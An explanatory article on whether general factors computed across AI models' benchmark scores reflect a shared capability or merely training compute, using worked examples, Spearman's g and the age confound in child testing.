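# Training compute and scale as a confound in general factors across AI models

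## What a general factor across AI models is

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. Psychologists introduced the idea to describe human test scores, and researchers now also compute general factors for AI models, mainly large language models. The tests for AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in areas such as mathematics or programming. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and a general factor summarizes this tendency with a single number for each model.

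Some organisations publish a number of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The paper explicitly assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, though it acknowledges that one model may be better than another at coding and worse at handling images.

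The number is hard to interpret because models also differ enormously in the computing power and data used to train them, and more of either tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Training resources may therefore be a confounder, a third variable that influences two others and makes them correlate without either affecting the other.

### From a table of scores to one component

Take five models and three benchmarks, with invented scores in percent correct.

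| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 70 |

The mathematics test is harder than the knowledge test, with an average of 30 against 60. To remove such differences, subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every score becomes a distance above or below the average model. Then correlate the columns in pairs. For knowledge the deviations from the mean are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and for mathematics −10, 0, −20, 10 and 20. Multiply them model by model and the products add up to 700. The squared deviations in each column add up to 1,000, so the correlation is 700/1,000, or 0.7. The other two pairs give the same figure, and the correlation matrix looks like this:

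| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A positive manifold is a pattern in which every correlation between different tests is positive. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this definition to real benchmarks and requires at least five models for each correlation, which is a low bar. Real tables have missing scores because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Krakauer's table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks but has only 42% of the scores, and the main analysis uses only the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks.

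The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance when the squared weights must add up to one. In the invented table, the three benchmarks are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 0.577. Model E scores 2.19 on the component and D scores 1.10. A, B and C all score −1.10, even though A is the best of the three at coding, B at mathematics and C at knowledge.

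The variance of the first component's scores is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is 2.4 here. The three standardised columns each have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component captures 80% of it.

There is a shortcut to that number. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first eigenvalue is

1 + (K − 1)r.

This is because each row of the matrix contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r, so multiplying the matrix by a column of equal weights returns the same column scaled by 1 + (K − 1)r, which is the eigenvalue. For the invented table, this gives 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021), in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*, state this rule and add that the remaining eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. They also give a version for unequal correlations, in which replacing r with the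 mean correlation gives a lower bound on the first eigenvalue.

The rule works well on real scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.79. The formula predicts 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, and Zhu's first eigenvalue is 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. (The small mismatch is no surprise, since the 0.79 averages rank correlations, which use only the order of the models.)

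Dividing the formula by K gives the first component's share of the variance, r + (1 − r)/K, which approaches r as the number of tests grows. So reporting that one component explains 79% of the variance in a large set of benchmarks adds very little to reporting that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.79, and neither figure shows why they correlate.

### The one-factor model

A principal component summarises scores. A factor model goes further and proposes a way in which the scores could have arisen:

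score = loading × factor + error.

The factor is a single number for each model. The loading is a number for each benchmark that measures how strongly the benchmark is related to the factor. The error covers everything else, such as skill specific to one benchmark or luck with the particular questions, and errors on different benchmarks are assumed to be unrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes this equation for individual benchmark questions, with one factor behind all questions across all benchmarks.

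With standardised scores, the equation implies that the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, each loading must therefore be √0.7, or about 0.84. The equation also implies that any two benchmarks are uncorrelated once the factor is held constant, so their partial correlation is zero. An analyst can check both implications against data.

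The equation doesn't require the factor to be an ability. If every benchmark score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, plus independent noise, that logarithm would fit the equation as the factor.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis often give similar results, and researchers use the first principal component as a stand-in for the general factor. Principal components summarize all the variance, including the part specific to each test, while factor analysis models only the variance the tests share. In the invented table, the factor accounts for 70% of the variance (0.84 squared) and the first component for 80%. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, ran both methods on the same four human tests and got 55% from the first component and 40% from the general factor. The gap narrows when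 there are many highly correlated tests. For twelve benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.79, it would be under two percentage points.

Published percentages can also differ because they use different denominators. Zhu reports that the first factor explains 79.4% of the total variance, but 74.5% of the *common* variance when three factors are extracted from the same scores. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, its share of the common variance would have been 100% by construction. Loadings also depend on how they are scaled. Krakauer lists loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks, but these are the component's weights. Multiplying them by the square root of the first eigenvalue (4.50) gives correlations with the component of roughly 0.93 to 0.98.

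Many analysts decide whether one factor is enough by using parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same shape. Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 reached with random data, so the test supported keeping one factor.

### Spearman's g

The human precedent dates from 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children's results in unrelated school subjects all correlated positively. Among six measures, from classics to telling musical pitches apart, the correlations ran from 0.40 to 0.83. Spearman attributed them to a general intelligence, which he labelled g. This general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in a varied set of human tests. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies. In every study,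 the tests correlated positively and a general component accounted for around 40% of the variance, sometimes more. They add that two different sets of tests, given to the same people, produce g factors that correlate highly, and that the cause of the pattern is still unknown. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed that tests could correlate without any general ability if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small independent abilities. g describes differences among people, so a person's position on it is relative to some population. The same is true of an AI model's position on a general factor across models.

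### Scale and its parts

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A program shows the model text and changes the parameters slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This text is the training data, and its amount is measured in tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb for a standard model is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. "Scale" here means training compute, parameter count and amount of training data taken together.

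Scale varies widely even in small samples. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor analysis of language models, included 29 models with 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, a ratio of about 1,300. The amount of training data, where it could be found, varied only from 180 to 400 billion tokens, so the differences in scale were mostly differences in model size. Researchers usually use the logarithm of compute or size, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step.

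They do so partly because of scaling laws, which relate scale to pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting text. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above some floor by roughly the same fraction. Benchmark scores are less regularly related to scale. Burnell and colleagues point to results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in which model size was closely related to performance on some tasks and unrelated to it on others. If that holds generally, scale cannot raise every score equally, and it should be able to explain more of the correlation among some benchmarks than among others.

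The models in a table are also related to one another. A base model is a pretrained model that developers train further to make other models. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions and released the results as InstructGPT. A lineage is all the models that descend from one base model through such fine-tuning or through merging. A model family is a set of models that one developer built by one recipe, usually at several sizes. GPT-3 is one such family, and Burnell and colleagues include four of its sizes, which they list at 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, so a single training run can yield dozens.

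Any of these can be the rows of a score table. Zhu's 96 rows, for instance, are configurations, and the same model can appear more than once with different settings for how long it reasons before answering. Keeping one row per model leaves 89 rows.

Whether a positive manifold appears can depend on which models are included, as the five invented models show. Suppose A, B and C had equal training compute, D ten times as much and E a hundred times as much. Without D and E, the correlation between every pair of benchmarks drops from 0.7 to −0.5. Among the three models of equal scale, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the others. The general factor came entirely from the two larger models, which outscored the other three on every benchmark.

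Real models may not behave like that, but the concern matters in practice to people who compile scores. Epoch AI cautions that its benchmark correlations depend on which models each benchmark covers, because general capability is strongly correlated with training compute and release date. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, measures how long a task an AI system can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. It is therefore unclear whether a factor computed across models that differ by orders of magnitude in scale measures something they share in how they solve problems, or mainly how much went into building each one.

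## How a shared cause makes abilities correlate: age in children, scale in models

Psychologists encountered the same problem in children long before it arose with AI models. A twelve-year-old usually knows more words, solves puzzles better and remembers longer strings of digits than an eight-year-old. If a researcher tests children of both ages together, these abilities will correlate across the sample, even if vocabulary does not predict memory among children of the same age. Training compute may make abilities correlate across models in the same way, and a little algebra gives the exact size of the effect.

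### Two sources of one correlation

Suppose that eight-year-olds average 20 points on both a vocabulary test and a puzzle test, and twelve-year-olds average 30 on both. Within each age group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and children's scores on one test are unrelated to their scores on the other. A researcher tests equal numbers of both ages and pools the results, so the overall average on each test is 25.

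Each child's distance from 25 has two parts. One is the distance of the age group's average from 25, which is 5 points up or down. The other is the child's own distance from the group's average. Each part contributes a variance of 25, so the total variance is 50. The covariance of the two tests, which is the average product of a child's two distances, splits in the same way:

total covariance = average covariance within age groups + covariance between the groups' averages.

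The covariance within the groups is zero. Between the groups it is 25, because the younger children average 5 points below the overall mean on both tests and the older children average 5 points above it. Dividing by each test's total variance of 50 gives a correlation of 0.50 between two abilities that are uncorrelated at any given age.

If the tests do correlate at 0.3 among children of the same age, the covariance within groups is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The total covariance is then 32.5, and the pooled correlation is 0.65.

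To put this generally, let h be the share of each test's variance that age explains, and let w be the correlation among children of one age. Set each test's total variance to 1. Age then contributes h to the covariance. What remains has a variance of 1 − h on each test and contributes (1 − h)w, so the pooled correlation is

r = h + (1 − h)w.

In the example h is 0.5, and the formula returns 0.50 for w = 0 and 0.65 for w = 0.3.

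The formula assumes that average scores on both tests rise in step with age and that age explains the same share of the variance on each. If age instead explains h₁ of the variance on one test and h₂ on the other, the first term becomes √(h₁h₂) and the second becomes w√((1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)). The first term is zero if age has no effect on one of the tests. It is negative if one ability rises with age while the other falls, so age can hide a correlation as well as create one.

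### Taking age out again

Solving the equation for w gives

w = (r − h)/(1 − h).

With r = 0.65 and h = 0.5, this is 0.15/0.5, which recovers the 0.3. It is the partial correlation for the special case of equal effects. The general formula needs the correlation between tests p and q and the correlation of each with the third variable v:

partial correlation = (r_pq − r_pv × r_qv) / √((1 − r_pv²)(1 − r_qv²)).

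When age explains a share h of both tests, each correlates with age at √h, and the general formula shrinks to the short one.

The general formula appears in Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), the paper that introduced g. Spearman complained that earlier researchers had risked false results by mixing subjects of all sorts and ages. He wanted to compare innate abilities, so he classed age, along with practice, as an "irrelevant" influence to remove. His experiments compared children's intelligence, as ranked by teachers, acquaintances or examinations, with their skill at telling apart similar tones, weights or shades of grey.

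Removing the effect of age had a different result in each of three groups. Among the 24 oldest children of a village school, it barely changed the correlation between intelligence and discrimination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.52. Spearman's correction was mild, though, because he first reduced age's correlations with the two measures from 0.42 and 0.37 to 0.38 and 0.18, using a procedure he conceded was "far from being theoretically exact". With the original figures, the correction formula gives 0.46.

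Spearman tested the next 36 children at the same school on pitch alone. Sharper hearing seemed to go with lower intelligence, with a correlation of −0.39. But age was strongly related to both measures, in opposite directions, at 0.69 and −0.81. With the effect of age removed, the correlation became +0.41. The −0.39 had also been corrected for measurement error. The raw correlation was only −0.25, which chance alone would produce about one time in three, so Spearman drew nothing from this group except a warning about irrelevant factors.

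The last group was 33 boys at a preparatory school, where older boys stood higher in class (age correlated with class rank at 0.76) but heard pitch no better than younger ones (−0.07). Spearman removed the effect of age by subtracting each boy's rank in age from his rank in school. A boy who came 20th in examinations and 22nd in age moved above one who came 15th and 16th. The correlation between intelligence and pitch discrimination rose from 0.45 to 0.69. This is the case in which h₂ is zero, and the formula gives the uncorrected correlation as 0.69 × √(1 − 0.76²) = 0.45.

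Spearman argued for a general factor from school rankings that had already been adjusted for age. Among the boys in this school who took music lessons, the adjusted rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.71 on average.

*Elaboration of Screening Scales for Mental Development Problems Detection*, a modern study of Russian preschool children, gives the correlations of four scales with one another and with age in days. Age correlates at 0.77 with general awareness, 0.42 with executive functions (such as self-control), 0.35 with motor skills and 0.29 with logical reasoning. Applying the formula to each pair of scales gives the right-hand column of the table.

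| Pair of scales | Correlation | With age held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Motor skills and logical reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Logical reasoning and executive functions | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Motor skills and executive functions | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Awareness and logical reasoning | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Motor skills and awareness | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Awareness and executive functions | 0.33 | 0.01 |

After the adjustment, the average correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.27, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 56% to 47%. The make-up of the factor also changes, as the correlation between awareness and the first component drops from 0.66 to 0.39, while the one for logical reasoning hardly changes. When a shared cause affects some tests more than others, the tests it affects most get the most weight in the factor, and an analyst who looks only at the percentage of variance will miss this.

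The formula removes only the linear part of an effect. If two abilities both grow quickly at age six and then level off, some of that shared growth will remain in the result and look like a link between the abilities. The formula also gives one number for all ages. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook, cautions that the correlation between two variables generally changes as the third variable rises, so a partial correlation can hide a trend. Correlations between abilities may also change with size in language models. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) sorted eight models into three size classes and found stronger correlations between basic abilities among the larger models, but each class had only two or three models, so this is weak evidence.

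### Children of one age

Intelligence tests adjust for age through norms. Testers convert a raw score to an IQ by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation* explains that this population is typically people of the same country and age. An eight-year-old and a twelve-year-old can therefore both have an IQ of 100 although the older child answers far more questions correctly. Because norms set every age group's average to the same value, the term for differences between groups in the covariance split disappears.

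A child's score has to be compared with the scores of children very close in age. *Continuous Norming Approaches*, a review of norming methods, opens with a child who gains six IQ points by growing a month older, because conventional norms divide children into a limited number of age groups. Capability indices for AI models usually have no norms for scale at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index resembles an IQ test, but it scores small and large models on the same scale, much as if a psychologist ranked pupils of every age by the number of questions they got right.

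g still appears among children of the same age, so it can't be only an effect of age. In *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, Lecerf and Canivez (2021) reanalysed data from the French edition of a children's intelligence test with 15 subtests. The standardisation sample had 1,049 children, divided into age bands, most spanning two years. They first extracted a general factor and then narrower ones, such as verbal comprehension and processing speed.

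| Age band | Children | General factor's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 201 | 33.0% |
| 8–9 | 204 | 33.8% |
| 10–11 | 200 | 37.1% |
| 12–13 | 181 | 33.0% |

Lecerf and Canivez found no trend with age, and a fifth band, ages 14 to 16, fit the same pattern. A general factor that explains about a third of the variance corresponds to a typical loading of 0.57, so it alone would make two typical subtests correlate at about 0.33. In the notation above, w is clearly greater than zero in children.

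The general factor at a single age also predicts results outside the test. In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children who took a reasoning test at age 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor from the earlier test correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of examination results. It contributed to success in all 25 subjects, but explained 58.6% of the variance in mathematics and only 18.1% in art and design. Since the children were all about the same age at each stage, age differences can't account for these results.

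Psychologists have therefore found that mixing ages inflates the correlations among children's abilities, and that substantial correlations remain among children of the same age. This doesn't settle whether the same is true of models, because the algebra doesn't determine w. But it does show that it would be informative to compare the correlations among models of similar scale with those in a sample of mixed scales.

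### One snapshot of each person

Researchers who study ageing adults have argued longer about age-mixed samples, because they want to know whether abilities decline together. Many studies tested people of different ages once each and found that abilities shared much of their age-related variance. Hofer and Sliwinski (2001), in *Understanding ageing*, pointed out that abilities can covary in such a sample because people differ from the start, because they age at different rates, or simply because the averages shift with age.

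Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, used algebra and a simulation to show that average change with age can produce high associations between abilities even when individual rates of ageing are unrelated. If ages are spread evenly over the range of the study, and two abilities change by an average of a and b points from the youngest to the oldest, this adds ab/12 to their covariance. (The 12 is there because an even spread between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12.) Two abilities that each fall by 12 points therefore gain a covariance of 12, even if people who decline quickly in one are no more likely than others to decline quickly in the other.

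Hofer and colleagues recommend sampling people from a narrow range of ages, which removes the shift instead of correcting for it afterwards with a formula. Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014), in *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, used a version of this design with Scots born in 1936. They measured how each person's abilities changed between the ages of 70 and 73, and tested whether changes in different kinds of ability were correlated.

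Lindenberger, von Oertzen and colleagues (2011) argue in *Cross-Sectional Age Variance Extraction* that statistical control is a weaker remedy. They criticize a common procedure that treats one ability, such as mental speed, as the route by which age affects another, such as reasoning. The analyst measures how much of the age-related variance in reasoning disappears after controlling for speed. If nearly all of it does, the natural interpretation is that slowing causes the decline in reasoning.

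Lindenberger and colleagues tested that interpretation algebraically. They assumed that each person has a starting level and a steady rate of change in both speed and reasoning, and derived a formula for the procedure's result. They entered values typical of research on adult ageing, over a span of 20 years, with a correlation of 0.5 between the starting levels. They set the correlation between the two rates of change to zero, so that a person's loss of speed did not predict their loss of reasoning. Across the settings they examined, the procedure still attributed between 77% and 100% of the age-related variance in reasoning to speed. A result of 100% was compatible with any correlation between the rates of change, from −1 to 1.

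One-off comparisons measure each person only once, so many different patterns of individual change could produce the same data. In such comparisons, eyesight and hearing account for almost all of the effect of age on intelligence, but when researchers follow the same people over time, changes in the senses and in intelligence are only moderately correlated. Lindenberger and colleagues note a similar gap in research on children. In one-off data, processing speed and working memory accounted for almost half of the growth in reasoning, but studies that followed the same children over time found a weaker connection.

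Molenaar disputed this pessimism about age-mixed samples in *Correct identification and explanation of age-related changes are always possible*, replying to Hofer and Sliwinski that their models define age ambiguously and presenting simulations in which data collected on a single occasion revealed the true sources of variation. The disagreement is partly about how much an analyst may assume. Lindenberger and colleagues assume straight-line change and one homogeneous population, and their result shows that the usual procedure can fail even when its own assumptions hold. The result doesn't rule out a richer model that succeeds when its additional assumptions are true.

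A table of released AI models shows each model at only one level of training compute. Holding compute constant can show whether models that do better than their peers in mathematics also do better in coding. It can't show whether mathematics and coding would improve together if a developer trained a given model with more compute. The two questions may have different answers.

### Ten unrelated skills

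The same algebra applies to AI models, with compute in place of age. Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten unrelated skills. Each score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in training compute. Each score also has variation unrelated to compute or to the other nine benchmarks, which is the error in the one-factor model. Suppose the fixed amount equals one standard deviation of this error.

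Equal slopes are a simplification, but real models sometimes come close to them. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that the basic abilities all rose with size at nearly the same rate. Three models from one family are too few to establish a rule, and Burnell and colleagues noted that performance on some tasks barely changes with size.

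If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of compute (to base 10) in the sample, compute contributes s² to the variance of each score and the separate variation contributes 1. The share that compute explains is therefore

h = s²/(s² + 1).

The skills are unrelated among models of equal compute, so w is zero and h is also the correlation between any two benchmarks. With s = 1.5, this correlation is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. By the rule in the previous section, the first component's share is 0.69 + 0.31/10, or 72%. With s = 0.3, the correlation is 0.09/1.09, or 0.08, and the first component's share is 17%, not far above the 10% expected if the ten benchmarks were unrelated.

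For models spread evenly over a range of compute, s = 1.5 means a range of about five powers of ten, and s = 0.3 means that the largest model had only about ten times the compute of the smallest. An analyst with the wide sample would report a strong general factor, and one with the narrow sample would report almost none. The results would differ only because of the spread of scale in each sample, since the benchmarks and the way compute produces skill are the same in both.

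The factor in the wide sample would also pass other checks. A model's average over the ten benchmarks would correlate at 0.98 with the logarithm of its compute. The average would also predict the model's score on an eleventh benchmark of the same kind, because that score would depend on compute too. Such predictions help someone choosing a model, but they aren't evidence of a common ability beyond what compute supplies.

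Now suppose the skills have a correlation of 0.3 among models of equal compute. The table compares the two cases.

| Standard deviation of log compute | Mean correlation, unrelated skills | First component | Mean correlation, related skills | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 17% | 0.36 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.65 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 72% | 0.78 | 81% |

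In the narrow sample, related skills yield a first component well over twice as large as unrelated ones. In the wide sample, the first component explains 81% of the variance for related skills and 72% for unrelated ones, a difference that sampling error could hide when there are only a few dozen models. A wide range of scale thus produces the largest general factor but the weakest evidence about whether skills correlate at a given scale. Parameter counts in Burnell and colleagues' sample span slightly over three powers of ten. If compute were spread evenly over a range that wide, its standard deviation would be about 0.9 powers of ten, enough to give unrelated skills a correlation of 0.45 in this hypothetical example.

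An analyst who knew the exact compute of every model would find a partial correlation of zero between the unrelated skills. With only an estimate, some of the effect of compute would remain. If the estimate captures 80% of the variance in log compute and its errors are random, the partial correlation between unrelated skills in the wide sample is (0.69 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.31. That is slightly more than the true correlation among the related skills. The first component would still explain 38% of the remaining variance.

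Spearman considered the same objection about age. Some children mature early, so age is an imperfect measure of growth, and controlling for age may leave differences in growth behind. He replied that the older boys in the preparatory school were no better at pitch than the younger ones, and that growth could hardly matter where age made no difference. That argument doesn't apply to most AI benchmarks, because large models usually outscore small ones. Parameter count is a rough measure of training compute because it leaves out how much text the model trained on. A correlation that remains after controlling for parameter count may therefore come from differences in compute that parameter count doesn't measure.

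### Where compute differs from age

The comparison between children and models has some direct support. *DevBench* (2024) compared how children, adults and models that handle both images and text responded to language tests. The weaker models responded more like younger children, and the stronger ones more like older children and adults. But the resemblance was much more closely related to a model's accuracy than to the number of examples it had trained on. If training data played the same role for models as age does for children, the number of examples should have predicted the resemblance better.

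A more serious difference is that training compute, unlike age, tends to vary with the other influences on test scores. Children age at the same rate whatever their talent or their parents' means, so age is mostly unrelated to those other influences, and psychologists can subtract its effect with some confidence. The developer who decides how much compute to buy also decides which text to train on, how to filter it, what design to use and how much further training to add. Developers with large budgets can usually afford better data and more experienced staff. They also test designs in small runs and reserve the most expensive run for a design that has done well.

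This bundling can make the effect of better data look like an effect of compute. In the example of ten unrelated skills, suppose that developers who use ten times the compute also have better data, which raises every score by a further half of a standard deviation. Scores then rise by 1.5 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. In the wide sample, the correlation between benchmarks rises from 0.69 to 0.84, and compute appears to explain all of it, including the part due to better data. Holding compute constant would remove the contribution of both. If data quality followed compute only loosely, part of its contribution would remain after controlling for compute and would look like a link between the skills themselves.

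Growing up also happens to one child, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion are separate systems, each trained from scratch, and the larger may have learned to solve the same problems differently. Age norms rest on a stable peer group, because this year's eight-year-olds are much like last year's. Models trained with equal compute in different years may be less comparable, because developers' methods improve. Whether an analyst should subtract the effect of compute depends on whether compute counts as an outside influence on a model's abilities or as the means by which the model acquired them.

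## When scale is a confound and when it is the mechanism

A table of scores doesn't record what causes what. A causal diagram uses arrows to make assumptions about causes explicit. An arrow from compute to a score means that changing the compute would change the score. Four diagrams matter for general factors across AI models, and several can be true at once.

- One capability: scale raises a single capability, which raises the score on every test.
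- Separate skills: scale raises many skills, each of which raises the score on its own test only.
- Shared resources: a developer's budget and the release date affect compute, the coverage of the training data and the amount of tuning, and all three affect scores.
- Selection: developers release only good models and evaluators keep only informative benchmarks, so the table omits the rest.

### One capability or separate skills

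Suppose ten thermometers hang in one room heated by a boiler. Their readings rise and fall together as the boiler burns more or less fuel, because they all measure the same room's temperature. Now suppose each thermometer hangs in its own room, and the boiler heats all ten rooms equally. The readings look the same, although no room's temperature affects any other's. In both cases, if the fuel is held constant, the readings vary only because of each thermometer's error, so the correlations disappear.

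The same thing happens with models if capability depends on scale alone. Let c be the logarithm of training compute, measured from its average. With one capability G, the score on test i is

G = ac, so score_i = λ_i G + e_i = λ_i ac + e_i,

where λ_i is the test's loading and e_i is its error. With separate skills S_i, it is

S_i = b_i c, so score_i = S_i + e_i = b_i c + e_i.

The equations are identical when b_i = λ_i a. Nobody observes G or S_i directly, so an analyst can always choose values that make the equations match. In both cases the covariance between tests i and j is b_i b_j times the variance of c, which is zero when c is constant. If compute accounts for 64% of the variance on every test, any two tests correlate at 0.64 across all models and at zero among models of equal compute.

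A general factor that vanishes at equal compute is not evidence against a single capability. If there is a single capability, G, it is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Compute affects the scores only through G, so holding compute constant also holds G constant and removes the general factor the analyst was looking for. But if the question is whether skill in mathematics itself improves coding, compute is a confounder, because it could raise both skills without either affecting the other.

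Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that compute raises a few capabilities, rather than just one, and that these capabilities determine every benchmark score. In their equations, model families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for the same ordering but adds measurement error to the scores. Kearns objects that ordinary factor models leave out scale, so the factor they find tends to be a proxy for model size.

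### When models of equal scale differ

Capability depends on more than compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, to each model's compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation and the developer 14%, while 47% remained unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation comes from how the study measured compute. Most of the models descend from 211 base models, and the study usually gives a fine-tuned model the same figure for training data as its base model. Score differences between two fine-tuned versions of one base model therefore count as unexplained.

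Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, is another source of variation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. That training also takes compute, so the comparison shows that capability can vary at roughly the same pretraining loss, but not necessarily at the same total compute.

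To allow for such differences, we can add a term u for everything besides compute that affects the single capability, so that G = ac + u. Two tests then have a covariance of λ_i λ_j Var(u) among models of equal compute, so a general factor remains. With separate skills, each skill has its own term, S_i = b_i c + u_i. If these terms are uncorrelated, no general factor remains among models of equal compute.

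The u_i may be correlated, though. Suppose developers differ in data quality, q, and better data raises each skill separately, so that u_i = d_i q + v_i. Two tests then have a covariance of d_i d_j Var(q) at equal compute, even though improving one skill would not improve another. The table gives numbers for tests with total variance 1, of which 0.36 is error. Where something besides compute matters, compute contributes 0.48 of the variance and the other influence contributes 0.16.

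| What determines the scores | Correlation across all models | Correlation at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| One capability, compute only | 0.64 | 0 |
| Separate skills, compute only | 0.64 | 0 |
| One capability, compute and other influences | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Separate skills, compute and unrelated influences | 0.48 | 0 |
| Separate skills, compute and shared data quality | 0.64 | 0.31 |

If skills have a correlation of 0.31 at equal compute, they must share some influence other than compute. That influence could be a single underlying capability, or it could be good training data that improves separate skills.

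The loadings can also help check whether compute acts through a single capability. If it does, a test's gain from compute is proportional to λ_i, and so is its loading among models of equal compute. The benchmarks that improve most with scale should therefore also have the highest loadings when scale is held constant. A similar check failed for age in the Russian preschool data, where general awareness rose most with age but correlated only modestly with the first component after adjusting for age. A failure among models would be evidence against a single capability, but a pass would be weaker evidence for one, because data quality might improve the same tests in the same proportions as compute.

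Holding compute constant can also create a negative correlation between skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models on twelve benchmarks and reports that different skills benefit from different trade-offs in how developers use compute. Suppose one skill depends mainly on parameter count and another mainly on the amount of training data. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so among models with equal compute, those with more parameters were trained on less data. They will tend to be better at the first skill and worse at the second, even though spending more compute on both parameters and data would improve both skills.

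### Budgets and release dates

In the shared-resources diagram, compute is partly a proxy for the developer's budget and the state of the art at release, so controlling for compute does not block the causal paths through data and tuning.

The routes are hard to separate in practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that training compute and algorithmic innovations are so highly correlated that it is difficult to credit progress to either. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of compute only within families that share a recipe. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimated effect on capability was 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. An analyst who wants to subtract the effect of compute from a table that mixes model families would have to choose among these estimates,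 and the largest would remove two-thirds more than the smallest.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that all ten major developers in their sample got more from a given amount of compute than small developers did in the same period. The advantage was a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft, though the estimates for some companies are very imprecise. Release date also matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index of 19 openly available reasoning models from the base model's perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Something other than better text prediction was raising the index, but we can't tell from release dates whether it was one general improvement or many separate ones.

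An analyst could also hold developer and release date constant. This would remove more of the correlation between scores that comes from shared resources, but if a single capability exists, it would also remove differences in that capability that came from better methods. Adding control variables narrows the comparison but doesn't establish whether scale is a confound or the mechanism.

### Models and benchmarks that never reach the table

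Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests (survivorship bias). This selection raises or lowers correlations depending on the release rule.

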